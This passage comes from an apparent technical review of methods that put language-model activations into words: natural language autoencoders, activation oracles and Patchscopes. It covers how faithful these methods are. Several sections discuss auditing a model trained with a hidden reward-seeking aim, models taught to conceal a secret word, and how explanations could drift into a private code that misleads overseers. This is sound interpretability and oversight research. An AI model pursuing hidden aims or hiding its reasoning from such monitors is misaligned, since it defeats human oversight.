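Here *h* is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and *ĥ* is the reconstructor's estimate. E is the average over many activations and the descriptions the verbalizer writes for them.

In each round of training, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation in a batch. Both halves then update their weights.

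The reconstructor's update is ordinary regression. Its input is a description and its target is the activation that the verbalizer was describing.

The verbalizer is harder to train because its output consists of separate words, the same problem that led Hendricks and colleagues to use REINFORCE. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also use reinforcement learning. The basic reward for a description *z* is the negative of its squared error:

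*r*(*h*, *z*) = −‖*h* − *ĥ*(*z*)‖²

For the open-weight models, they used a method called GRPO, which compares descriptions of the same activation with one another. Suppose the verbalizer writes four descriptions, whose errors are 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The rewards are the same numbers with a minus sign, and their average is −0.25. The last description is 0.15 better than average and the first is 0.15 worse. The update makes the last two descriptions more likely and the first two less likely, with the largest changes for the first and the last. (GRPO also divides these differences by their spread.)

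The researchers use the negative logarithm of the error as the reward to reduce the influence of a few very large errors. Scaling the activations to length 1 already does this, so they now think the logarithm may be unnecessary. In informal tests without it, training was slower but the writing was noticeably better.

They also subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the text readable:

penalty = β × KL(current verbalizer ‖ verbalizer after the warm start)

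The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is the same measure that CAuSE uses, but here it compares the probabilities that two versions of the verbalizer give to whole descriptions. If the current version writes a description that is now eight times as probable as it was after the warm start, that description adds ln 8, or about 2.08, to the average that makes up the divergence. The verbalizer can therefore adopt unusual wording only if that wording improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty. The penalty keeps the text close to the style of Claude's summaries but does not check whether a description is true.

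### Fraction of variance explained

A squared error of 0.14 means little by itself, because it could be small or large depending on how much activations differ from one another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − *L* / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

The vector *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that returned this average for every description would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1.

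Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to this average is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.2) for the first and (0.4, 0.8) for the second:

| Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 |
| (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 |

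The average error is 0.14, so the FVE is 1 − 0.14/0.5 = 0.72.

The NLAs typically had an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised FVE by about the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, FVE rose from 0.38 to 0.71 after a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. The model card for a smaller NLA that the team released, *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av*, lists an FVE of 0.752. Other researchers have since used the method, and *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an NLA for Qwen3-8B trained for 500 rounds with groups of eight descriptions.

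An FVE of 0.7 means the text leaves out 30% of the variance, and the missing part may matter more than its size suggests. Suppose each activation in the example had a third number, either 0.1 or −0.1, that determined whether the model would refuse a request. Reconstructing this number perfectly would give an FVE of 0.73, while ignoring it would give 0.71. A description gets a higher FVE by covering whatever varies most, which may not be what most influences the model's output.

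### The best case for this view

The strongest evidence for NLAs is that their descriptions have helped people discover new things. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation where it answered in Russian, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that the training data contained foreign-language conversations in which only the question had been translated into English, and they found examples when they searched the data.

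The same clue would have been hard to get from a system that answers questions about activations, because nobody would have known to ask about Russian. Such a system can also respond to a leading question with a plausible guess. An NLA receives no question, so its mention of Russian is better evidence.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden aim. The model behaved in ways it had learned would earn high scores from reward models, the networks that rate a language model's answers during training. For example, it put chocolate in recipes. An AI agent then tried to find the common cause of the model's odd behaviour. According to Anthropic, the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it could use an NLA, and in less than 3% when it could use only other tools. The agent had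 no access to the data that had created the hidden aim, and the NLA had been trained on ordinary text.

The 15% success rate is low, and it depended on choosing a suitable layer. NLAs for a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the aim behind them. Still, the comparison is good evidence that the text contained useful information about the model that the other tools missed.

On five tasks where the researchers knew what the activations should encode, descriptions also became more informative as training progressed. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6 on one task. The answers could probably have been found in the original text too, so these tests are more useful for comparing stages of training than for showing that an NLA is needed.

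Other researchers have had some success with the method beyond its original use. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the altered model and gave the difference to an NLA. For most of the altered models, the NLA's text revealed the word. The NLA had been designed to describe whole activations, so it must have learned something more general than how to summarise a passage.

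Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar system at about the same time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the system's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. This test is easier than it sounds, because ten well-chosen yes-or-no facts can distinguish 1,000 items. Chalnev took the result mainly as a sign that the reconstruction worked, not that the descriptions were good.

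### What the loss does not require

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their loss does not require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to what the activation encodes. The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, so they could in principle develop a private code. For example, the verbalizer could write "teapot" whenever an activation encoded Russian, and the reconstructor could learn to interpret "teapot" that way. The reconstruction could then be perfect even though the text would mislead human readers.

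Something like this happened in early experiments without the warm start, when the text in some runs became garbled although FVE kept rising. The researchers have not seen it since they added the warm start, and paraphrasing the descriptions lowers FVE only slightly. But they expect enough training to eventually produce a private code, and the quality of the writing declined steadily even in successful runs.

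The verbalizer could also get a good score by repeating the passage that the target model had read. The reconstructor could then compute the activation much as the target did, but the text would explain nothing. The limit of about 500 tokens prevents the verbalizer from copying the longer training passages in full, but its descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences.

One way to check for a private code is to test the descriptions on a reconstructor that did not train with the verbalizer. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares the scores of the original reconstructor and an independent one. It also compares reconstructions with the wrong activations to establish the score expected by chance. If only the original reconstructor can use a description, it and the verbalizer probably share a convention that other readers lack.

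Even an independent reconstructor would test only what the activation encodes. WeNLEX and CAuSE require the rebuilt state to produce the classifier's decision, whereas the NLA loss does not take the target model's output into account. The NLA loss also does not require the statements in a description to be true. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an NLA whose warm start used deliberately false summaries reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one trained normally.

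## Does the text come from the network described or from the one that writes it?

An explainer can write accurate text about a target network while learning nothing from it except what the input was. The 2016 definition model wrote passable sentences about a bird from the species name alone, and a modern language model can guess far more. If a target's activations preserve most of the input text or picture, an explainer can recover that input and answer from its own knowledge. The answer may be right, but the explainer would give the same one for any other target that preserved the input.

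Researchers have tested this mainly on language models, because they can teach a language model facts that appear in no input and are absent from the explainer's training data. If the explainer outputs such a fact more often than chance, the fact must have come from the activations, whereas a confident wrong answer came from the explainer itself.

### Asking about another model's activations

Patchscopes, which Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no training when the target and the explainer are copies of the same model. For example, after the target processes a text about the New Zealand fifty-cent coin, a researcher copies the target's activation for the last token. The researcher then runs the explainer on an unfinished phrase such as "The official currency of x", replacing the explainer's own activation for "x" with the copied one. The explainer continues the phrase.

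LatentQA, which Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced the same year, is the task of answering any question in ordinary language about a model's activations. Their training method, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), gives the explainer the activations of every token at one layer of the target, followed by a question, and trains it to predict a written answer. Like the captioning systems, the explainer learns from written examples. These are based on synthetic conversations in which a system prompt, an opening instruction to the assistant, sets a rule or personality. In one, the assistant has to talk like a pirate, and the question is about its tone.

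### When the input alone is enough

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information about a model privileged if people can get it by inspecting the model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They suspected that the usual tests of Patchscopes and LIT did not require privileged information.

Those tests cover six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport and the constellation a star belongs to. Li and colleagues repeated them with two models of about 8 billion weights, Llama 3 and Ministral, using each as both target and explainer. They counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared within the first 20 tokens. For comparison, they gave the same model the original text and the question, without any activations.

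| Method | Average accuracy, Llama 3 | Average accuracy, Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Neither method did better on average than the model that only read the text. Patchscopes did worse despite generous scoring. The researchers inserted each activation into every layer of the explainer in turn, which gave 32 answers for Llama 3, and counted it as a success if any answer was right. The method was also unstable. When they ran the same calculations in a different order, the average for Llama 3 rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

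Because both methods score 0.64, this benchmark cannot show whether LIT uses the target's own processing. LIT may still use it, since two methods can reach the same score in different ways.

Li and colleagues then tested whether an explainer could recover the input text from the activations by training another copy of Llama 3 only for this task. Given the activations of all tokens, which LIT also receives, it reproduced the input almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU. When an ordinary Llama 3 answered the questions from these rebuilt texts, its accuracy again averaged 0.64.

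With only one activation, as in Patchscopes, the rebuilt text kept the general form but lost the details. For example, the rebuilt version of a phrase about a team "moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" had the Emirates Stadium instead. Even so, answers based on the rebuilt texts matched Patchscopes on about half of the tasks.

### People who exist only in the target's training data

To separate the target's knowledge from the explainer's, Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a collection of biographies and interviews about 72 people who do not exist. Each person has a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. The collection comes in three versions:

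- In the plain version, names hint at the answers. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket.
- In the shuffled version, the researchers reassigned the attributes at random, so Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing.
- In the fantasy version, names and attributes are both invented. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

They trained a separate target on each version, while the explainers trained on none of them. A target then read only a sentence such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the explainer had to complete a phrase about his country. These are the results for Llama 3:

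| Version the target learned | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT's score of 0.72 is twice that of the model that read only the name, but part of that gap comes from the scoring, since the text-only model tended to write long answers that ran past the 20-token limit. The shuffled version is more revealing, because accuracy fell to 0.03 when only the target's knowledge changed and the names and questions stayed the same.

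The researchers also compared the explainer's answers for the shuffled target with the original countries, which that target had not learned. LIT's accuracy against these was 0.94, so its text was almost always wrong about what the target had learned. For example, the target had learned that Mohammad Aziz was French, but the explainer gave a country that suited the name.

Patchscopes seemed to do better on a few attributes, scoring 0.24 for favourite sport and 0.27 for board game in the shuffled version. But it gets 32 attempts, and there are not many popular sports to guess from. A model without activations scored 0.19 on both attributes when it also had 32 attempts.

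They also did the reverse, teaching the fantasy facts to the explainer but not the target. This experiment used 200 invented people and at most ten possible answers for each attribute. A faithful explainer should have scored zero, since the target had not learned these facts. LIT scored between 0.12 and 0.45, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes between 0.24 and 0.50. With so few possible answers, many of the correct ones were probably lucky guesses, but even those used invented words that the target had never been trained on, so the explainer had attributed its own facts to the target.

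The target's knowledge made no visible difference to LIT's score. LIT averaged 0.27 over the six attributes in this test and 0.24 when the target had learned the facts too, although the questions in the second case were about people missing from the explainer's own training.

The wording of a question can also determine the answer. After the target had processed the text about the New Zealand coin, LIT answered that the currency was "indeed the Shekel" when a prompt stated that it must be the shekel. LIT gave the correct answer, the New Zealand dollar, when another prompt tentatively suggested the forint.

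These experiments show that an explainer can present its own knowledge as the target's. They are weaker evidence that it cannot read the target's knowledge at all, because that knowledge may not have been in the activations. The fantasy target named the right country 86% of the time when the researchers prompted it directly. But a model may retrieve a fact only when the prompt requires it, and "My name is Gravos Brixuna" does not require a country. In the version with 200 people, a linear probe trained directly on the target's activations averaged only 0.25, when guessing among ten answers would give at least 0.10. If the activations contained so little information, an explainer relying only on them could at best have reported that the answer was unclear.

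### What activation oracles recovered

The main reply is *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025). An activation oracle is a LatentQA explainer with much broader training. It was trained on about a million examples, including 64,000 questions about system prompts and 336,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. In the other 600,000, the oracle received the activations of a few tokens and predicted the words before or after them. The words to predict never overlap with those tokens, so copying them is not enough. But predicting the earlier words still means recovering the input, so this training does not remove the problem that Li and colleagues raised.

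The target's activations enter the oracle through placeholder tokens, which are question marks in its prompt. At an early layer, the oracle adds a rescaled copy of the target's activation *v* to its own activation *h*:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

If *h* is (3, 4) and the target's activation *v* is (0, 20), their lengths are 5 and 20. The oracle shrinks *v* to (0, 5) and adds it to *h*, which gives (3, 9). Because the oracle always rescales *v* to the length of *h*, only the direction of *v* affects the result. This lets one oracle handle activations from different layers, which can differ greatly in size.

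Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on a new shuffled version of PersonaQA with 100 people. They trained each oracle only on activations from the original model, then applied it to a copy that had learned the shuffled facts. On three open-weight models, the oracles' accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full training. The target models themselves were over 80% accurate when asked directly. On Claude Haiku 3.5, oracle accuracy reached 35%, although adding more kinds of training data made no clear difference there.

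An accuracy of 14% is low, but the increase is some evidence that the oracles read the activations, because neither the names nor the explainer's general knowledge could supply shuffled facts. The evidence is not conclusive. The untrained explainer may have scored low partly because it handled the question format poorly, and an oracle that had only learned to answer briefly with a popular sport would also score higher than the untrained explainer. A cleaner baseline would be the same trained oracle reading a target that had never learned the facts.

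The researchers also suggest that the scores were low because the targets' knowledge was fragile. When the questions were rephrased as yes-or-no questions, the targets' own accuracy dropped from over 80% to about 55%, barely above chance. Such fragile knowledge may be only weakly represented in the activations, which supports the more lenient reading of the zeros in the fantasy version. On the yes-or-no questions, the oracles for two of the models were more accurate than the targets they were reading.

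In another test, Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without stating it. The oracle received activations from a conversation that did not contain the word, so it could not have found the word just by recovering the text. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on activations.

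*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an even better control using the same kind of model. Three copies of one model, each trained to conceal a different word, processed identical text. A natural language autoencoder's verbalizer, trained only on the original model, then described their activations. For each copy, the descriptions named that copy's own word at 12% to 25% of the positions where the text was the same. A verbalizer that merely recovered the text would have produced the same answer for all three copies. Only the target model changed, so the differences must come from it.

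Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tried to rule out the input as the source. They combined the activations of the first three words of an analogy and gave the result to a verbalizer. In the best position, 80% to 87% of the descriptions contained the missing fourth word. Their controls indicate that the answer came from the combined activation rather than from the separate words. But this is a weaker test of the target's knowledge, because the verbalizer can presumably complete common analogies too.

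Some of these explainers therefore report things that only the target had learned, but unreliably. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often output wrong guesses and seldom indicate uncertainty. Further training on a specific target does not always fix this. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that fine-tuned oracles can miss some concepts that a probe can still recover.

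### Hidden traits of authors

In November 2026, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reported that Qwen3-8B did better with descriptions of its activations than with the text itself. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found in their tests that reading the text was as good as reading the activations.

The task was to identify a trait of the author that the text did not state. The researchers used 901 blog posts by people in three age groups, 996 prose excerpts from three periods between 1700 and 1920, and 849 English essays by writers from nine native-language groups. They removed documents that gave the answer away. Qwen3-8B guessed the trait either from the document or from an autoencoder's descriptions of its activations at four to eight random places in the document. The researchers tried 32 wordings of the question, and with almost all of them the model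 guessed more accurately from the descriptions.

They interpret this as latent knowledge, meaning that Qwen3-8B encodes the trait but cannot report it when asked. This is plausible because an author's period or native language helps predict the next word, so training on next-word prediction favours encoding it. Training as a chat assistant rarely involves guessing an essay writer's native language.

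The descriptions may also have worked as a better prompt. They are long, with eight samples for each position, and they describe the kind of document being read. A model that overlooks old-fashioned spelling in a novel may answer correctly once a description mentions it. The autoencoder could have learned to mention such details from its warm start, which used summaries by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

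Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was even with the descriptions, which shows that much of the evidence was in the documents. Opus's weakest result was for the age of bloggers, where the autoencoders also stopped improving early in training.

The verbalizer receives one activation at a time, and Li and colleagues could recover only the rough form of a text from one activation. The verbalizer is therefore unlikely to have rebuilt the whole document and then analysed its style, which favours the latent-knowledge interpretation. But it may not need the whole document, because a few clumsy phrases can suggest that English is not the writer's first language. The November paper also gives an idea of how much of an activation a few words can account for. A network that read only the last 12 tokens of a text rebuilt the activation with an FVE of 0.64, while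 an autoencoder that received the activations of 12 tokens reached about 0.8.

A direct control would train another copy of Qwen3-8B on the same summaries, but have it describe the documents instead of the activations. If its descriptions helped as much, the benefit would come from the prompt. If they helped less, the activations would have added something this model could not get from the text. Without this control, the result is good evidence that the descriptions are useful, but only moderate evidence about where their content comes from.

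Another of the paper's tests concerns the target's behaviour, which could not be determined from a description of the document. Qwen3-8B answered 31 multiple-choice questions. A small square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. In some cases the mark misled the model, and in others the model would have given the same wrong answer without it. A judge read a description of the activation at the last square and had to decide which had happened. Scores improved during the first 100 rounds of training, but more training and improvements to the method did not raise them further.

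According to the same paper, Karvonen and other researchers found in 2026 that autoencoders and several other activation-based methods did not help predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. A reader with only the transcript predicted this just as well. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

### Activation oracles for image generators

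In November 2026, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu applied the method to an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*. This diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each of 28 steps to produce a picture. Their oracle, built on Llama 3, answers questions about the finished picture from activations recorded partway through generation.

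The generator has 1,024 activation vectors at each layer, arranged in a 32 × 32 grid. A small convolutional network condenses them into 64 vectors of the size that Llama 3 accepts. The researchers trained this network jointly with adjustments to Llama 3, using about 2.5 million question-and-answer pairs from 500,000 generated pictures. The questions cover both details that the user's prompt specified and details that it left to the generator, such as the colour of the letter when the prompt was only "capital letter a".

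The evaluation includes a control with shuffled activations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at step 6, when the picture is still very blurred. Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the answers.

| Source of the answer | Details in the prompt | Details not in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle without activations | 12.2 | 35.9 |
| Oracle with another picture's activations | 22.2 | 37.5 |
| Vision-language model shown the picture so far | 24.0 | 43.5 |
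| Oracle with the right activations | 55.3 | 66.6 |

Using language alone, the oracle without activations was right about more than a third of the details missing from the prompt, even though the researchers had discarded the questions that were easiest to guess. More than half of the full oracle's accuracy on these questions therefore required no information about the particular picture. The full oracle was 29 percentage points more accurate, which is good evidence that its answers depend on the activations.

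The oracle might still have recovered the prompt from the activations and guessed the rest, the same objection that Li and colleagues raised. Yamamoto and colleagues checked this by giving the prompt to an ordinary Llama 3. It got 80% to 90% of the details specified in the prompt right, much better than the oracle. But on details missing from the prompt, the oracle did better than both Llama 3 and a vision-language model that received the prompt and the unfinished picture. So the activations must have contained some of the generator's own choices.

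The team also tested whether the oracle's answers depend on parts of the generator that affect the picture. They used gradients to find the components that most influenced an answer, such as whether the picture was a watercolour or an oil painting. They then replaced those components' outputs with outputs from a picture that had the other value. Replacing 32 of the 1,375 components changed the attribute in 86% of cases, compared with 60% when a vision-language model guided the choice of components and 12.5% when the components were random. Most explainers for image classifiers have faced weaker tests of whether the network uses what they describe. However, the researchers trained their oracles on only one generator and relied on AI judges.

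The result does not carry over directly to classifiers. An image generator produces the details that its prompt leaves out, so a correct answer about one of them reveals something the network did. But a classifier receives a finished photograph, and a correct statement that the bird in it is yellow may show only that the classifier preserved its input.

### The same test for an image classifier

A version of PersonaQA for classifiers would need facts that the classifier has learned, that no photograph shows, and that conflict with what the caption writer has learned. For example, a researcher could randomly assign each of 200 bird species to one of ten home countries and train a classifier to output the country from a photograph. The classifier might learn to label American goldfinches "Chile". Its features would then have to group birds that have only their assigned country in common.

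Swapping the species names in an ordinary classifier's training labels would not be enough, because the classifier could keep the same features and change only its last layer, which the explainer does not read.

The researcher would next teach the caption writer a different random list, in which American goldfinches come from Japan. A translator would learn to connect the frozen classifier's features to the frozen caption writer, using captions that give the classifier's countries for 150 of the species. The test would use photographs of the other 50, including the goldfinch. The classifier has learned their countries, but the translator has never seen the right answers. Each possible answer would then point to a different source:

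| Country in the explanation of a goldfinch photograph | Likely source |
|---|---|
| Chile | the classifier's features |
| Japan | the list taught to the caption writer |
| United States | the caption writer's general knowledge |

Guessing would match the classifier's country about 10% of the time. A linear probe trained on the same 150 species should also be tested on naming the country for the other 50. If the probe failed, the features might not contain the country in a form that carries over to new species, so an explainer's failure would prove little. This check would avoid the uncertainty about the zeros in PersonaQA.

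The researcher could then repeat the experiment with the same photographs and caption writer but a second classifier, trained on another random list. A faithful explanation of the same goldfinch should now name a different country.

The papers on TExplain, DeViL and the 2016 bird explainer report no experiment of this kind, and Yamamoto and colleagues studied a generator. Someone may have run it elsewhere, but it is not a standard test for explainers of image classifiers. The nearest result is DeViL's heat map for the word "pizza", which changed with the classifier even though the language model and captions stayed the same. But that comparison included no conflicting fact that the language model could have produced instead.

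## Does a description that identifies an internal state also describe it truly?

A description might single out one activation among thousands and still be false, even if all its content came from the target network. Similarly, a bicycle's serial number lets the police match the bicycle to its owner but contains no information about how the bicycle works. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this objection to the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which scores a description by how well a reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it. Šekrst and Geld object in particular to Anthropic's announcement of the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text". They fear that regulators who read this will treat an NLA's output as testimony.

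### Why a false sentence can score perfectly

The argument has four premises:

1. A description of an activation is faithful only if the activation really plays the role that the description gives it in producing the output.
2. The training score measures only how close the rebuilt activation comes to the original.
3. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor must learn from the text which activation it is, but not what that activation does.
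4. A clause about the activation's role therefore earns credit only for moving the reconstruction closer, and a false clause can move it just as close as a true one.

If all four hold, a good reconstruction does not show that the description is faithful.

Šekrst and Geld give the example of an activation that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". Suppose it actually helps the model soften bad news, and its value is (0.6, 0.8). The reconstructor has learned to return (0.6, 0.8) for any text that mentions the two words, although unusual vocabulary can change the result.

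| Description | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to "sorry" and "unfortunately" | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 |
| Responds to "sorry" and "unfortunately"; softens bad news | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 |
| Responds to "sorry" and "unfortunately"; estimates the reader's social class | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 |
| Responds to "sorry" and "unfortunately"; cushions unwelcome tidings | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 |

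The third description is false but allows a perfect reconstruction. The fourth is true but scores worse because of its odd wording. A researcher could test the descriptions by suppressing the activation. If the model then began to give bad news bluntly, that would support the second and fourth descriptions and count against the third.

Šekrst and Geld take their standard from an earlier experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the model's internal feature for Texas with one for California, it answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This result supports the claim that the Texas feature was a step toward the answer, which a reconstruction score can't do. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first suggests why the model was representing Texas.

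The second and third premises follow from how the loss works, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues would not dispute them. The first premise is too strict. If an activation encodes Texas, "Texas" is a true description of what it encodes, even if it leaves out what the model does with that information. The objection is therefore much stronger against claims about how the model uses an activation than against claims about what the activation contains.

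The fourth premise shows only that a false clause can score as well as a true one, not that this often happens. The reconstructor is a copy of a language model that can already interpret English, so a true statement may usually be the easiest way to get it to produce the right activation. Experiments are needed to find out whether this is the case.

### Ordinary English or a private code

In the extreme case, a description could identify an internal state without describing it truly because it was written in a code shared only by the verbalizer and the reconstructor. To test for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. These changes should have destroyed a code that depended on particular words or on the order of the points. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) fell only slightly, and the drop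 did not grow during training. FVE fell substantially when they rewrote the text to remove contradictions or condensed it to two or three sentences. But these changes also remove information, so the larger drops are not good evidence of a code.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a similar result for an NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. Another model reworded the descriptions of 60 conversations without changing their meaning. The median rewording moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as replacing the description with one of a different conversation. Shuffling the individual words moved it 15.2% as far, so the reconstructor relies on word order. About 5% of the rewordings moved it over 25% as far, and nothing in their text shows why.

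The descriptions also change with the activations in a way that arbitrary labels would not. In their analogy experiment, Blasi Núñez and colleagues added the activations of two words and subtracted that of a third. The descriptions often mentioned the added words but almost never the subtracted one, even though it was closely related to one of them. If an NLA's descriptions were like serial numbers, there would be no reason to expect the description of "king" minus "man" plus "woman" to include anything about a queen.

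These results are good evidence that the descriptions carry their information in ordinary English, but they do not show that the descriptions are true. If a feature softens bad news, the false description "estimates the reader's social class" would keep its meaning in French just as well as the true description "softens bad news".

### How many of the claims are true

Researchers can check a description's claims about the text the model was reading, even though they can't look up what an activation does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract such claims from descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations and compare them with the text. Many were false, and the rate stayed about the same throughout training.

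Claims about general themes were the most reliable. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of the Opus NLA's claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the NLA identified the subject correctly but named a source, "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such false claims confabulations. They advise reading the descriptions for themes and checking anything important by another method.

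Repetition also helps to identify true claims. The team described the last ten tokens of each passage separately and found that a claim about the final token was more likely to be true if it had also appeared at earlier positions. But neighbouring activations contain much the same information, so the verbalizer may make the same wrong guess from each.

To test whether the reconstructor could check facts, the team deleted one claim at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. Deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those related to the passage raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, and the team describes the reconstructor as only a weak check on any single claim.

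Šekrst and Geld think the second trend supports their argument. A false claim about a Korean king still helps the reconstructor, because it narrows the subject to Korean history. If the score measured truth, they argue, being close to the subject would not help. Deleting true claims may worsen the reconstruction more simply because they are, on average, the closest to the subject. They add that if the loss penalised falsehood, false claims should have become rarer during training, and they didn't. This seems right. The deletion test shows that truth and good reconstruction are correlated, but too weakly for training to make the descriptions more accurate.

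Training an NLA on falsehoods tests the question more directly. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the researchers asked Claude to write false summaries for the warm start. One passage advertised a workshop on a Latin American textile art and broke off after the word "wheat". Claude wrote that the craft began in 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages, but quoted the final word correctly. The resulting NLA rebuilt activations almost as well as one trained normally. But Claude Opus 4.8 judged only 0.7% of the claims in that NLA's descriptions plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA.

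Even the normal NLA became less accurate during reinforcement learning, with its share of plausible claims falling from 21% to 7.6%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed flat. The results differ perhaps because the model here was much smaller and had less training data. Claims did not become more accurate in either case as reconstruction improved.

The researchers offer two explanations for how false descriptions can allow such accurate reconstruction. One is that a few true fragments provide most of the information the reconstructor uses. They trained another NLA using only the last paragraph of each summary, which concerns the final token, and it reached an FVE of 0.67, close to the normal 0.70. The other is that the false claims still vary with the text in a regular way, which the reconstructor can learn to interpret.

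In a further experiment, training did remove text that the warm start had introduced. The researchers ended every warm-start summary with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Reinforcement learning eliminated it within 100 rounds. When they instead had Claude work a love of Carthage into the summaries, 9% of descriptions still mentioned the city after 100 rounds and 0.6% after 200. This is encouraging because the warm start can't easily give a model opinions it doesn't have. But a sentence that appears in every description can't help the reconstructor tell activations apart, so training would have removed it even if it had been true.

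### Finding the activation and finding the true account

Slava Chalnev saw this problem in his own results for *Cycle consistent activation oracles* (2026). In the retrieval test mentioned earlier, the success rate was 95.7% among 1,000 candidates. He also tested whether the descriptions contained simple facts about the text by having GPT-5 read a description and answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text was about sport. For comparison, he trained a linear probe to answer the same question from the activation.

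| Question about the text | Probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| What is the gender of the person described? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Is it about sport? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Is it in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Is the subject singular or plural? | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Is it in a given language? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The probe scored higher every time, although it had the advantage of being trained on each question separately. The language result is the most striking, because guessing would score about 50%. Adding multilingual text to the training data raised the language score to 78.5%.

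The gap was even clearer for arithmetic. Chalnev gave the model unfinished sums and took the activation just before the answer. For sums with two-digit answers, none of 50 descriptions contained the right answer, and only 52% contained its first digit. A probe got the first digit right every time, so the activation did contain it. The descriptions mostly mentioned numbers like 5, 10, 12 and 15, whatever the answer was.

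In another case, the text was about Alice giving apples to Bob, but the description had Sarah giving away marbles. Even with the wrong name and objects, the description would be enough to distinguish the activation from those of 999 unrelated texts. A retrieval test with unrelated candidates can't detect such errors, so the candidates have to be different descriptions of the same activation.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a test with both kinds of candidate, using the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and real conversations with a chatbot. The reconstructor produces an activation from each description, and the score is that activation's cosine similarity to the original. In the first version, the NLA's own description is scored against descriptions of other conversations. In the second, it is scored against copies of itself in which another model has changed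 one claim. For example, the model changes a description of a conversation about trademark compliance so that it mentions copyright compliance instead, and leaves every other word the same.

The original description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations, but only 60.2% of those with its altered copies. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure, 47.1% to 72.8%, includes chance. The altered copies still retrieved the right activation from among 40 candidates 94.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the originals.

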